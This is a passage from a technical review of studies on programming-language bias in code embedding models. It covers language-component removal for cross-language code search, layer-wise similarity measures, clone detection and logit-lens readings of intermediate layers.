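Centring lowers CodeBERT's scores in every pool. It also hurts StarEncoder and UniXcoder when the pool includes the query's language, which is presumably what Utpala and colleagues mean by harm in three cases out of five. StarEncoder's gain of 9.4 points with one target language comes almost entirely from C queries, whose score rises from 20.27 to 76.68. With CS-LRD, the score for C queries reaches only 21.30.

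Besides the mixing of syntax and meaning, a mismatch between datasets may contribute to the harm. Utpala and colleagues subtracted averages computed from GitHub files, while XLCoST consists of short tutorial programs without comments. If the gap between the two datasets' averages varies by language, centring leaves an offset that still marks the language. A projection avoids this along the directions it deletes, because it sets those coordinates to zero whatever their values.

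The harm also depends on how the embedding is made. When Utpala and colleagues used CodeBERT's first-token state instead of the average, centring raised its score with one target language from 47.23 to 62.84, and CS-LRD raised it to 73.45. When they used GraphCodeBERT with the output of the small network that processes the first-token state, centring cut the score from 14.76 to 2.58 in the pool that included the query's language. Anyone using centring on a new model therefore has to test it with that model and embedding type.

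UniXcoder, whose training had already aligned code in different languages, gains almost nothing from any removal method. When the pool includes the query's language, it scores about twice as high without any correction as CodeT5+ does after CS-LRD. Utpala and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes others apart. They trained for three epochs in batches of eight, mixing translation pairs from several languages. Afterwards, removing the language component brought no significant benefit in either code-to-code or text-to-code search. Removal is thus a substitute for alignment that takes little computation, useful for models that have not been trained to align languages.

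### Searching with an English description

For text-to-code search, the researchers took English queries from CodeSearchNet and looked for the matching function in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python or Ruby. With one programming language in the pool at a time, the average scores were as follows:

| Model | Before removal | Centring | LRD | CS-LRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
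| StarEncoder | 2.07 | 12.64 | 2.36 | 3.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 11.27 | 19.92 | 12.96 | 13.87 |
| UniXcoder | 46.58 | 49.72 | 46.76 | 49.34 |
| CodeT5+ | 74.29 | 72.84 | 73.67 | 74.24 |

Here centring is the best method for every model except CodeT5+. It triples CodeBERT's score, but only to an MRR of 0.37 out of 100, which is still too low to be useful. When the pool combines all six languages, centring raises UniXcoder's score from 36.45 to 39.46, although it did not improve that model's code-to-code search.

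CodeT5+ shows the reverse pattern. Its training included a contrastive task that matched English descriptions with code, and removal slightly lowers its score. Yet the model had a severe language problem in code-to-code search. This training evidently did not stop it from placing unrelated programs in the same language near each other.

The gains depend on removing an English component from the query as well as a programming-language component from the code. To see why, write the query's embedding as **g** + **a**, where **g** marks English and **a** carries the content, and write **c** for a candidate program after removal. Their cosine is

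$$\frac{\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\|\mathbf{g}+\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{c}\|}$$

The term **g**·**c** does not depend on what the user asked for. It adds the same amount to a program's score on every query, which favors programs whose vectors point in the direction of **g**. If **g** is large, this term can outweigh the match in content. Removing **g** from the query eliminates the term.

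One hundred snippets per language were enough to change the code-to-code scores because the random error in a mean shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 100 snippets, that error is a tenth of the spread among individual embeddings. CS-LRD's results varied less between draws than those of the other two methods.

### Language bias in current embedding models

Developers now mostly build code search on models trained specifically to produce embeddings. In *Lost in the Latent Space*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 such models. Those with published sizes range from about 100 million to 8 billion parameters. The researchers used 3,712 problems from the contest site Codeforces, with one solution each in C++, Java and Python. Each solution was used to search all the solutions in the other two languages, and a search succeeded if the ten nearest results included a solution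 to the same problem. Random ranking would succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time.

CodeR, a code embedding model from 2025, succeeded in 99.6 per cent of searches, Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 99.1 per cent, and UniXcoder in 12.6 per cent. Size does not explain the difference, because Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B reached 14.2 per cent while the much smaller Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B reached 94.2 per cent. Models that were better at finding programs for the same problem tended to be worse at finding programs by the same author (the correlation between the two success rates was −0.93). Training for one kind of similarity seems to make the other less prominent. Sun and colleagues caution that the models may have seen the public contest data during training.

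This test measures search across languages, but it cannot reveal language bias in the strict sense because its candidate pool excludes programs in the query's own language. Given a Python query, a model could score near-perfectly and still rank fifty unrelated Python programs above the correct Java one if the pool included them. No published study seems to have tested current embedding models with the query's language included, or to have applied centring or CS-LRD to them.

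The closest result is from Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. Without using language labels, they subtracted the collection's mean from each embedding and deleted the direction along which the collection varies most. On XLCoST, this raised the MRR of BGE-M3, a multilingual retrieval model, from 0.438 to 0.451 on a scale of 0 to 1, and that of Qwen3-Embedding-8B from 0.440 to 0.447. The share of correct results among the first six rose by about three percentage points for both. Subtracting the mean alone did not improve BGE-M3's results. These scores are not comparable with Utpala and colleagues', because the benchmark's official scoring differs from theirs. The gains are small and come from a cruder operation, and the deleted direction may have little to do with language.

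In *UniCoR*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) compared search within and across languages, mainly on older models such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder. Python queries had an average MRR of 64.2 against Python programs and 49.82 against Java programs. They infer that the representations are not language-agnostic. But Java queries against Java programs scored only 46.59, so the Java pool may have been harder to search.

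Their remedy adds a penalty during training, called maximum mean discrepancy, that grows as the distributions of two languages' embeddings diverge. Centring only aligns the averages, whereas this penalty can also respond to differences in spread and shape. Together with contrastive training, it improved MRR by an average of 8.64 per cent over the best earlier model.

*Bridging the Programming Language Gap* (2026) begins by converting programs in different languages into syntax trees with a common format. In a two-dimensional plot, the resulting embeddings still clustered by language, and they grouped by task only after cross-language training. Such plots can distort distances, but this one suggests that a common syntax format does not by itself remove the language component.

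The overlap between languages also varies from pair to pair in newer generative models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* looked for the best intermediate language for code-to-code search and found that no single language was best.

Removal probably would not improve the best current models much, judging by UniXcoder and the fine-tuned models in Utpala and colleagues' tests. It is less clear whether it would help general-purpose models such as BGE-M3 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which did badly on the Codeforces problems.

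### From better search to meaning

Better search after removal shows only that the deleted component was hurting search, though Utpala and colleagues treat it as evidence that the remaining component is semantic. As in the earlier digit example, search could also improve if the remainder recorded only variable names, because XLCoST's translations share those names.

With one target language, CS-LRD raised CodeBERT's score by 18 points, and centring raised GraphCodeBERT's by 11. These gains are hard to explain, because every candidate is in the same language and a fixed language component cannot favour one over another. In the earlier example with four programs, the Python sort had a cosine of −0.6 with the Java sort and −0.8 with the Java search, so the correct program was already first. Deleting the language coordinate left the order unchanged. The order also stays the same whenever the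 shared components have equal length and are at right angles to the language component.

Removal must therefore have done something other than cancel a preference for one language. It may have corrected for differences in vector length, or deleted features that vary among programs in the same language, such as wordiness. One could test this by deleting the same number of directions unrelated to language and checking whether search improves as much. Utpala and colleagues did not include this control. The small gains that Yang, Meng and colleagues obtained without language labels are a reason to include it.

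XLCoST is also a poor guide to whether a model can recognise equivalent programs by different authors. BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B have almost the same MRR on it, 0.438 and 0.440. On the Codeforces problems, where contestants generally write their own solutions, BGE-M3 succeeds in 18.4 per cent of searches and Qwen3-Embedding-8B in 99.1 per cent. UniXcoder scores 97.6 on XLCoST with one target language but fails in seven out of eight Codeforces searches. The contest programs differ from XLCoST's in more than their names, and Qwen3 may have met some of them in training. Still, neither a high score on XLCoST nor an improvement on it guarantees abstraction.

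Other experiments confirm that wording strongly affects embeddings. Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite HumanEval-X programs without changing their behaviour, and measured how far each rewrite moved the embedding. In the most heavily edited group, changing names, layout and comments moved the embeddings of all 14 models further than rewriting loops and branches did. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the average cosine fell by 0.076 when names, layout and comments changed, and by 0.037 when loops and branches did. The same model still found nearly all the Codeforces solutions, so sensitivity to wording does not rule out a representation that also reflects what a program does.

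Wording can also outweigh relevance in search rankings. *SACL* (2025) replaced meaningful identifiers and docstrings (descriptions that programmers put inside functions) with standardised ones. When every program in the collection was changed this way, the retriever GIST-large ranked the correct result 87th on average. When only the correct result was changed, its average rank fell to 288th because irrelevant programs with better documentation moved ahead of it.

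*Across Programming Language Silos* (2025) draws a more favourable conclusion from a test that removed natural-language text from the code collection. On average, 77 per cent of the first five results from Qwen3-Embedding-8B were still relevant, compared with 56 per cent for BGE-large, an older general-purpose model. The paper attributes most of the benefit of retrieval to the programming logic itself. That follows only if the test also removed variable and function names, which can be informative even in code without comments.

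## Similarity of equivalent programs across a model's layers

Utpala and colleagues' search tests mostly compared programs at the last layer. A generative model computes its next token from that layer's hidden states, so earlier layers might represent what a program does more clearly. To test this, researchers embed each program at every layer and look for the layer where parallel programs are closest together. Both Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, and Kargaran and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, but the first team found this layer in the middle of the network and the second found it just before the end. The teams measured closeness in different ways, which may account for much of the disagreement.

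### Why a high cosine can mean little

Cosine similarity is easiest to interpret when unrelated vectors are roughly at right angles. In code models, unrelated vectors point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* averaged the cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs of contest programs at every layer of three models. The table gives the lowest and highest averages across the layers.

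| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Mean-norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 |

The mean-norm ratio is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. It is 1 when all the vectors are identical and 0 when they cancel out. For a large set of vectors of equal length, the average cosine of random pairs is the square of this ratio. CodeLlama's lowest ratio, 0.85, gives an average cosine of 0.72, close to the measured minimum of 0.74. The high cosines between unrelated programs therefore come almost entirely from one large vector that all programs share.

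A component shared by all programs can make their vectors similar whether or not the programs are equivalent. The earlier vectors for the digit functions have a first coordinate of 3 for Python and −3 for Java. If every program also has a fourth coordinate of 10, for whatever all code has in common, the cosine between the Python and Java digit sums is 0.84. This is little evidence that the model recognizes equivalent programs, because the cosine between the Python digit sum and the Java digit product is 0.83. If the common coordinate grows to 20 at the next layer, the two values rise to 0.96 and 0.95, although the coordinates that distinguish the programs haven't changed.

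Raw cosine similarity can therefore rise or fall across layers only because the common vector's contribution changes. The direction of this error is hard to guess. In CodeLlama, random pairs are least similar around the middle layers, so the common vector would tend to hide a peak there in the similarity of equivalent programs.

The same problem occurs with human languages. *MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences in 116 languages with their English translations and with unrelated English sentences. Languages with a higher average cosine similarity to their translations also tended to have a higher average similarity to the unrelated sentences, with a correlation across languages of 0.92 in Gemma 7B and 0.91 in Llama 7B.

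### Three measures of closeness

Let $c_{ij}(\ell)$ be the cosine, at layer $\ell$, between program $i$ in one language and program $j$ in another, numbered so that parallel programs have the same number. The simplest measure is the average cosine of the $n$ parallel pairs:

$$A(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{ii}(\ell)$$

It includes no mismatched pairs, so it cannot separate the similarity of equivalent programs from the similarity of all code.

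The MEXA score counts how often a parallel pair beats its competitors:

$$\mu(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\!\left(c_{ii}(\ell)>\max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij}(\ell),\,c_{ji}(\ell)\}\right)$$

The symbol **1**(·) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If program *i* is the digit sum, for example, the pair counts only if the Python version is closer to the Java digit sum than to any other Java program, and the Java version is closer to the Python digit sum than to any other Python program. If the cosines were random numbers, the chance that a given pair counts would be 1/(2*n* − 1), because the correct cosine has to be the largest of 2*n* − 1 values. With 100 pairs, the probability of scoring 0.05 or more by chance is 0.00016.

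The measure was originally developed to estimate how well a model trained mainly on English handles other languages. On a reading test in 116 languages, its correlation with accuracy was 0.93 for Gemma 7B and 0.84 for Llama 7B, compared with 0.77 and 0.65 for the average cosine similarity between translations.

The remaining measure is the same-problem minus random-problem contrast from *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, computed after subtracting the average vector of all programs in the comparison:

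$$D(\ell)=\underset{\text{same problem}}{\operatorname{avg}}\cos(\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_i,\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_j)-\underset{\text{random problems}}{\operatorname{avg}}\cos(\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_i,\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_j),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{e}}=\mathbf{e}-\bar{\mathbf{e}}$$

Both averages use pairs of programs in different languages. The mean-centring here subtracts the same vector from every program's representation, so it leaves the language component in place. The centring in earlier sections subtracts a separate average for each language.

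Applied to the four digit functions at three imaginary layers, the measures give these values:

| Language coordinate | Common coordinate | Average cosine, parallel pairs | Average cosine, mismatched pairs | MEXA | Centred contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.11 |
| ±3 | 20 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.11 |
| ±1 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.67 |

MEXA stays at 1 throughout because the correct match always has the highest similarity, and the size of the margin does not affect the score. Like the Codeforces search test, MEXA never compares two programs in the same language, so it cannot detect language bias. For example, at the first imaginary layer, the two Python functions have a cosine of 0.99 although they do different things.

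The centred contrast removes the effect of the common vector but still depends on the size of the language component. That component adds the same amount to the dot products of matched and mismatched pairs, so its contribution cancels in the subtraction. However, it also lengthens the vectors, which makes both cosines less sensitive to everything else. When the language coordinate falls from 3 to 1, the contrast rises from 0.11 to 0.67, although the shared component is the same.

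### Similarity in the middle layers

Yin and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They took functions from HumanEval-X in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, averaged the hidden states over all tokens at each layer, and ran three experiments.

In one experiment, Yin and colleagues renamed variables within a language, replacing the programmer's own names with random strings of two to seven letters and digits and leaving keywords and library names unchanged. They reran the benchmark's tests and kept only the functions that still passed. They measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of each original function and its renamed version. Similarity was highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and remained high throughout layers 31 to 43 of Qwen.

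Another comparison used functions that solve the same problem in different languages, such as Python and Java, with their names unchanged. Similarity was again at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen. For some language pairs it peaked a little earlier, and for others it declined slowly afterwards.

In the third experiment, they trained a linear probe at each layer to predict a token's place in the program's syntax. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, with a node for each construct, such as a function definition, a loop or an arithmetic operation. Each probe used a single token's hidden state to predict the type of node the token belongs to. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again towards the final layers.

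Yin and colleagues call the two bands "concept layers", where the models represent a program's logic independently of its language. Similarity is also fairly high in the early layers, so the similarity curves alone do not identify these bands. The middle layers differ from the early ones because their high similarity coincides with a low score on the syntax probe.

The score could be low even if the model has not replaced syntax with meaning. In the lowest layers, the hidden state for `while` is still close to the word's own vector, so a probe can predict "loop" from the word alone. As the layers mix in context, the word's identity may become less prominent, which could lower the probe's accuracy. The probe is also linear, so it may miss syntax that is encoded nonlinearly. A second probe that predicts the token itself would show whether its accuracy falls along with the first probe's.

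The bands also lie at different relative depths. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its band runs from a quarter of the model's depth to just under half. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B has 64 layers, and its band runs from just under half to two thirds. Two models are too few to tell whether size, training data or architecture causes the difference.

A larger problem is that both similarity experiments average raw cosines. The study does not report how similar unrelated functions are at the same layers, so part of each curve may reflect the common vector. For example, the renaming experiment does not test anything like the altered digit function from the start of the report, which keeps the original names but multiplies.

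The renaming experiment also stays within one language, so an original Java function and its renamed version share their keywords, punctuation, layout and library calls. A Python function and its Java translation differ in syntax but tend to share names. Each experiment therefore leaves some surface overlap that could keep similarity high. Yin and colleagues did not compare Python originals with renamed Java translations, which would remove more of this overlap.

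### Finding clones with one layer's embeddings

Pieces of code that do the same thing are called clones. Clone detection is a more demanding test because it includes pairs that don't match. Yin and colleagues labelled two programs as clones if the cosine between their embeddings at a given layer exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold on separate validation pairs but did not train the models. They measured success with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported clones that are real) and recall (the share of real clones found).

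| Model | Best layer | F1 from embeddings | F1 from prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 0.823 | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 38 | about 0.86 | 0.768 |

Both best layers fall within the concept layers. In the prompting baseline, the model reads both programs and judges whether they are equivalent.

This result bears on the cross-language claim only if the pairs cross languages. Yin and colleagues call the benchmark CodeNet_clone and cite *The Struggles of LLMs in Cross-Lingual Code Clone Detection* (Moumoula, Kaboré and colleagues, 2024) for it. That paper pairs Java programs with programs in ten other languages, in a benchmark of 6,000 clones and 6,000 non-clones built from XLCoST and CodeNet. If Yin and colleagues used the CodeNet pairs as published, every pair crosses languages. They discuss equivalent code from different languages, which is consistent with this, but they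 do not list the language pairs or say whether they kept only their own five languages.

If the pairs do cross languages, this is better evidence for the concept layers than the average cosines. Contestants wrote the CodeNet programs independently, so matching names should help less than in HumanEval-X, and the common vector cannot distinguish clones from non-clones.

The comparison with prompting is less impressive because Llama's prompted F1 of 0.684 barely beats labelling every pair a clone. On a balanced benchmark, that gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. Base models often follow instructions poorly, so the low score may be weak evidence of what information the model has.

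In Moumoula and colleagues' tests on CodeNet pairs, prompting GPT-3.5-Turbo gave an F1 of 0.82, about the same as Llama's best layer, while prompting four smaller models gave between 0.43 and 0.58. A classifier trained on labelled pairs, using embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, reached 0.986. The prompted models are now old, but *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) also found that general language models did worse than dedicated embedding models. The middle layers of a generative model therefore contain useful information about equivalence, but thresholding cosine similarity recovers less of it than a trained system can.

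### A peak near the end

Kargaran and colleagues (2025) computed MEXA scores for CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B using 581 GeeksforGeeks programs, each available in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. Random vectors would give an average of about 0.5 correct pairs out of 581.

The scores rose through most of the network, apart from an early dip around layer 2. Just before the last layer they averaged about 0.9, or more than 500 correct pairs out of 581, and then they dropped. C# aligned best overall in both models, but only slightly better than Java and the other C-family languages. Python aligned worst. Python and PHP each aligned best with JavaScript. Llama 3.1 scored higher than CodeLlama for every pair of languages, even though CodeLlama's training focused on code.

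Kargaran and colleagues take the value of 0.9 as a sign that the programs are parallel. It may also be high because versions of the same program share variable names and usually comments, which makes them easy to match.

Yin and colleagues found that similarity declined in the upper layers of the same Llama model. The two results need not conflict, because their measures respond differently to the language component. If that component grows near the top, where the model prepares output in a particular language, raw cosines between languages will fall, but MEXA will not as long as the correct program still scores higher than the other candidates. In the imaginary layers above, increasing the language coordinate from 1 to 3 lowered the average cosine from 0.98 to 0.84 and left MEXA at 1.

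This could also explain why clone detection peaked so early. That test applies one threshold to all pairs. If Java programs are generally closer to C# than to Python, a threshold that works for Java and C# will miss clones between Java and Python. The test therefore favours layers where the language component is small. MEXA, by contrast, ranks candidates separately for each pair of languages and needs no threshold.

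How the teams built their embeddings may matter too. Yin and colleagues gave every token equal weight, while Kargaran and colleagues weighted tokens by position, so the last token of a forty-token function counted forty times as much as the first. A function's first tokens can differ between languages, as in `def digit_sum` and `static int digitSum`, so giving them equal weight could lower the similarity between languages, perhaps more at some layers than at others.

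The choice of measure cannot fully explain the late peak. In earlier work on human languages, Kargaran and colleagues used the same model, score and weighting and found low alignment in the first layers and high alignment in the middle. In two-dimensional plots for Llama 3.1 8B, sentences clustered by language at the input and at the last layer, but sentences from different languages mixed at layer 13.

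Code may differ from human languages because of what comes next in the text. Near the top of a generative model, hidden states increasingly reflect the token the model is about to predict. A French sentence and its English translation continue with different words, while the Python and Java digit sums both continue with `total`, `n` and `10` at corresponding points. Late hidden states for parallel programs could therefore be similar because the upcoming tokens are the same. HumanEval-X translations also tend to share names, so shared upcoming tokens would explain the difference between code and human languages better than the difference between the two code studies. Computing MEXA on HumanEval-X with both ways of averaging would help separate these explanations.

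### The contrast after mean-centring

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* also used programs with less deliberate overlap, taken from contest submissions in the xCodeEval benchmark. The researchers chose problems with solutions in at least seven of eleven languages. For each problem and language, they kept the shortest submission that had passed the tests, which left 7,735 programs.

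The researchers also controlled for program length. Python solutions averaged about 280 characters and Rust solutions about 1,700, and a longer program's vector averages more hidden states. Language pairs with a larger difference in length had less similar average vectors. They therefore kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the ratio between the longest and shortest average lengths by language from 6.1 to 1.6. Length may still have some influence, because a difficult problem tends to need a longer program in any language, so solutions to the same problem may be closer in length than random pairs even within this range.

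The centred contrast was positive across the relevant layers of StarEncoder, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and strongest at intermediate to late depth. The paper plots the curves but does not name the peak layer for each model. This range overlaps with Yin and colleagues' band in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but does not match their band in Llama, which begins a quarter of the way up, or a peak immediately before the last layer. The two studies have no models in common, and only CodeLlama also appears in Kargaran and colleagues' code study.

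A separate probe, which predicted a problem's topic tags from the embedding of a solution, worked best at similar depths, about 50 to 60 per cent of the way up CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder. In StarEncoder, accuracy varied less with depth and peaked later. The tags describe the problem, so the probe doesn't test whether an embedding distinguishes a correct solution from a wrong one.

A positive contrast can be too weak to identify the right program. In the paper's test of intermediate languages, embeddings from halfway up the network were used to find each program's counterpart among 100 candidates. The mean reciprocal rank, on a scale of 0 to 1, averaged between 0.19 and 0.22 depending on the intermediate language, while random ordering would give about 0.05. Both programs were first mapped into a third language's space, which probably lost some information because the maps were fitted on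 only 107 pairs of programs. Even so, the scores are far below the near-perfect matching of the GeeksforGeeks programs.

A linear probe also identified the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of all three models, including the middle layers. If Yin and colleagues' models behave the same way, their concept layers represent both the programming language and what equivalent programs have in common, so they are not literally language-agnostic.

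## Words decoded from intermediate layers

A high cosine shows that two programs lie close together without showing what they have in common. Researchers can get some idea by turning hidden states into words. A generative model does this at its last layer, where it multiplies the hidden state by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to earlier layers. The probability it gives to token *t* at layer ℓ is

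$$p_\ell(t)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_t\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_\ell)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\mathbf{u}_{t'}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_\ell)}$$

where **u**ₜ is the row of the output matrix for that token and **h̃** is the hidden state after the model's usual rescaling. At the last layer this is the model's real prediction of the next token. At a middle layer it is roughly what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. The lens can produce readable words because each layer adds an update to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so states at different depths stay partly comparable.

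### A word is not a language of thought

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama-2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. The prompt listed French words with their Chinese translations and ended with *fleur*. The last layer produced the Chinese word for "flower", but the lens decoded the English word from the middle layers. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens decoded nothing recognisable from the first 40, mostly English from the next 30 and Chinese from the last ten.

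English words decoded from middle layers don't show that the model translates into English and then out of it. Suppose a hidden state has three coordinates, which stand for "an interval of numbers", "write this in Rust" and some other fact about the program. The output vector for `range` is (1, 0, 0) and the one for Rust's interval operator `..` is (½, 1, 0). If a middle layer's state is (4, 0, 9), then, ignoring the rescaling, `range` scores 4 and `..` scores 2, so the lens makes `range` about seven times as likely. If later layers add 4 to the Rust coordinate, `..` scores 6 and becomes the more likely token. The top token changes from an English word to a Rust operator, although no coordinate stands for English.

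The third coordinate has no effect on either score. The lens cannot detect anything at right angles to the output vectors, even if later layers use it. Wendler and colleagues measured how closely the largest model's states aligned with the output vectors. For the first 70 layers, the typical cosine between a state and an output vector was about 20 per cent of that between two output vectors, and it then rose to 30 per cent. They concluded that the middle layers work with concepts closer to English words than to Chinese ones, probably because the model was trained on so much English.

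The lens has other weaknesses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information the model uses may never rank first. The middle layers also aren't trained for this kind of readout. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, restricts its analysis to the last ten layers partly because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated.

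*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM. The tuned lens corrects for this by adding a map at each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. This training makes the tuned lens unsuitable here, because the maps would learn to turn an English-like intermediate state into the final Chinese or Rust token.

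### Translating between seven programming languages

Kargaran and colleagues applied the logit lens to CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B while the models translated code. They used the seven languages in their GeeksforGeeks collection, which gives 42 translation directions. Each prompt contained four short constructs, such as a class definition, in both languages, followed by a program to translate. After every prediction, they replaced the model's token with the correct one so that an early mistake could not affect later predictions.

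The ten most likely tokens at each layer were looked up in an English dictionary and in lists of keywords and built-in names from 22 programming languages. In the first half of the layers, these words had almost no probability. From about layer 15 of 32, the probability of English words and keywords rose steeply and at first exceeded that of the expected token, meaning the correct next token in the translation. It then fell as the expected token's probability rose. Much of that rise came in the last three layers in Llama 3.1, while in CodeLlama it was more gradual.

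Among the programming languages, the output language's keywords scored highest, followed by those of C++ and C#. The input language had less influence. The models may still have represented it at that point, because the lens shows only predictions of the next token, and a Java keyword is usually a bad prediction in a Python program.

In a separate illustration, CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, which was not one of the seven languages. A Rust loop over the numbers 0 to 9 begins `for i in 0..10`. In the intermediate layers, the lens gave `interval`, `range`, `until` and `ten`, none of which is a keyword in Java or Rust. `range` is a built-in in Python and a keyword in Go, and `until` is a keyword in Ruby. The lens also gave `through` at the same position as `until`.

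The model cannot have produced `until` by copying the characters of `..`, so the hidden state reflects more than the spelling of the next token. But the model did not necessarily use Python, Ruby or English as an intermediate step. Java's standard library has a method called `IntStream.range`, Rust's documentation calls `0..10` a range, and Kotlin programmers write `0 until 10` for the same interval. Training on such material could lead a model to represent these words near the operator in many ways.

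### The effect of long word lists

The prominence of C++ and C# may be partly due to the method. Both have some of the largest keyword lists, as Kargaran and colleagues mention, and a decoded word counts towards every language whose list contains it. If the middle layers produced common English words at random, a list of 100 such words would get about four times as many hits as a list of 25. The word `and` is in the English dictionary, but it is also a keyword in Python, an alternative to `&&` in C++ and part of C#'s pattern syntax, so finding it in a hidden state is weak evidence of which of these languages the state is close to.

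The same problem affects English, whose dictionary is far longer than any keyword list. Programmers also choose English names, so a correct prediction of the variable name `total` adds to the English score unless the count excludes the expected token.

List length cannot explain the rise and fall with depth, because the lists are the same at every layer. It also cannot explain the lead of the output language, because each of the seven languages was the output in six of the 42 directions. It could still affect the ranking of the other languages. One could correct for this by dividing each language's hits by the number expected from random vocabulary tokens, but Kargaran and colleagues report no such correction. They would have preferred a dictionary that matches each keyword to its equivalents in other languages and in English, but this is hard to build because some keywords have no equivalent.

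C# also aligned best with the other languages on the MEXA score, which uses no word lists. This supports the idea that C# programs lie close to their counterparts in other languages. But four of the other six languages were C, C++, Java and JavaScript, which share much of C#'s syntax, so surface overlap could also explain the high average.

### "And" at the commas of a Python list

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that language models map different kinds of input, such as English, Chinese, code and images, into one space. They also expect that words in the model's main training language can be decoded from that space. Their code experiments use Llama-2 and MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python programs.

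One experiment covered all 6,923 commas inside lists. After `[1.0, 2.0,` the next token belongs to another number, whereas an English sentence might continue with "and". In the middle layers, the lens gave `and` a higher probability than the actual next token, but in the last layers the order reversed. The words `or` and `not`, included for comparison, scored lower than `and`.

This fits their hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is possible: the model may favour `and` after any comma, whether or not it has recognised a list, because "and" often follows commas in English prose. The comparison words "or" and "not" don't rule this out, because they follow commas less often. Comparing list commas with commas elsewhere in a program would be more informative.

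Wu and colleagues also examined 540 arguments in function calls. Until the last layers, the hidden state just before an argument was closer to the argument's name, such as `end`, than to the expression the programmer had written, such as `n`. The test covers many different words and excludes cases where the name and the expression were the same. However, for functions defined in the same program, the name appears earlier in the text, so the model could have taken it from there.

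They then intervened on 159 one-argument calls to Python's `range`, which accepts either an end point alone or a start and an end. In each call, they added the output vector for "start" minus the one for "end" to the hidden state at the opening bracket in layer 17. At the best strength, 67 per cent of the calls became `range(0, …)`. The model wrote `0` rather than `start`, so the later layers must have turned the added vector into a suitable Python value. This is better evidence that the model uses such directions than any of the readouts provides. However, Python's documentation also calls this argument `start`, so the vector may represent the Python term as much as the English word.

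These experiments support only the conclusion that Llama-2's middle layers sometimes favour an English word that fits the code, and that one such pair of words can affect one Python function. Because they use only Python, they cannot show that programming languages share anything with each other. Wu and colleagues chose a few targeted cases because equivalent English and Python passages are hard to find, and these are naturally cases where there is an obvious English word. Most code has no such word. For example, it is unclear which single English token should appear before `//=` in the digit sum.

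### Which programming languages lie closest to English

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* measures how close programming languages are to English without decoding. The researchers computed the cosine between programs in each of eleven languages and randomly chosen English problem descriptions, halfway up StarEncoder, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They again kept programs of 200 to 800 characters and subtracted the average vector, this time of the code and English texts together. Without the length limit, the rank correlation between a language's closeness to English and its average program length reached 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder, so the ranking would have been nearly worthless in some layers.

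In all three models, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English, and Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest away. Program length is unlikely to explain the remaining differences, since the C++ programs in the restricted sample were the shortest on average.

Shared words do not explain the order well either. As a control, the researchers split identifiers into words and counted how many distinct words the code and the descriptions had in common. Java had the largest overlap but was near the bottom of the models' rankings, while Python and Ruby had less overlap and were near the top. The mismatch remained when they removed programming keywords and common English words such as "the". The control ignores punctuation such as braces and semicolons, which also contributes to an average of hidden states. These marks can't be the whole explanation, because JavaScript and Kotlin use braces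 too.

Because the pairs were random, the result concerns languages as a whole and does not show that a Python program lies near the description of its own problem. The researchers' search test, which matches programs through a third language's space, addresses that question more directly.

| Query | Best intermediates by average rank | Rank expected by chance | Python's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
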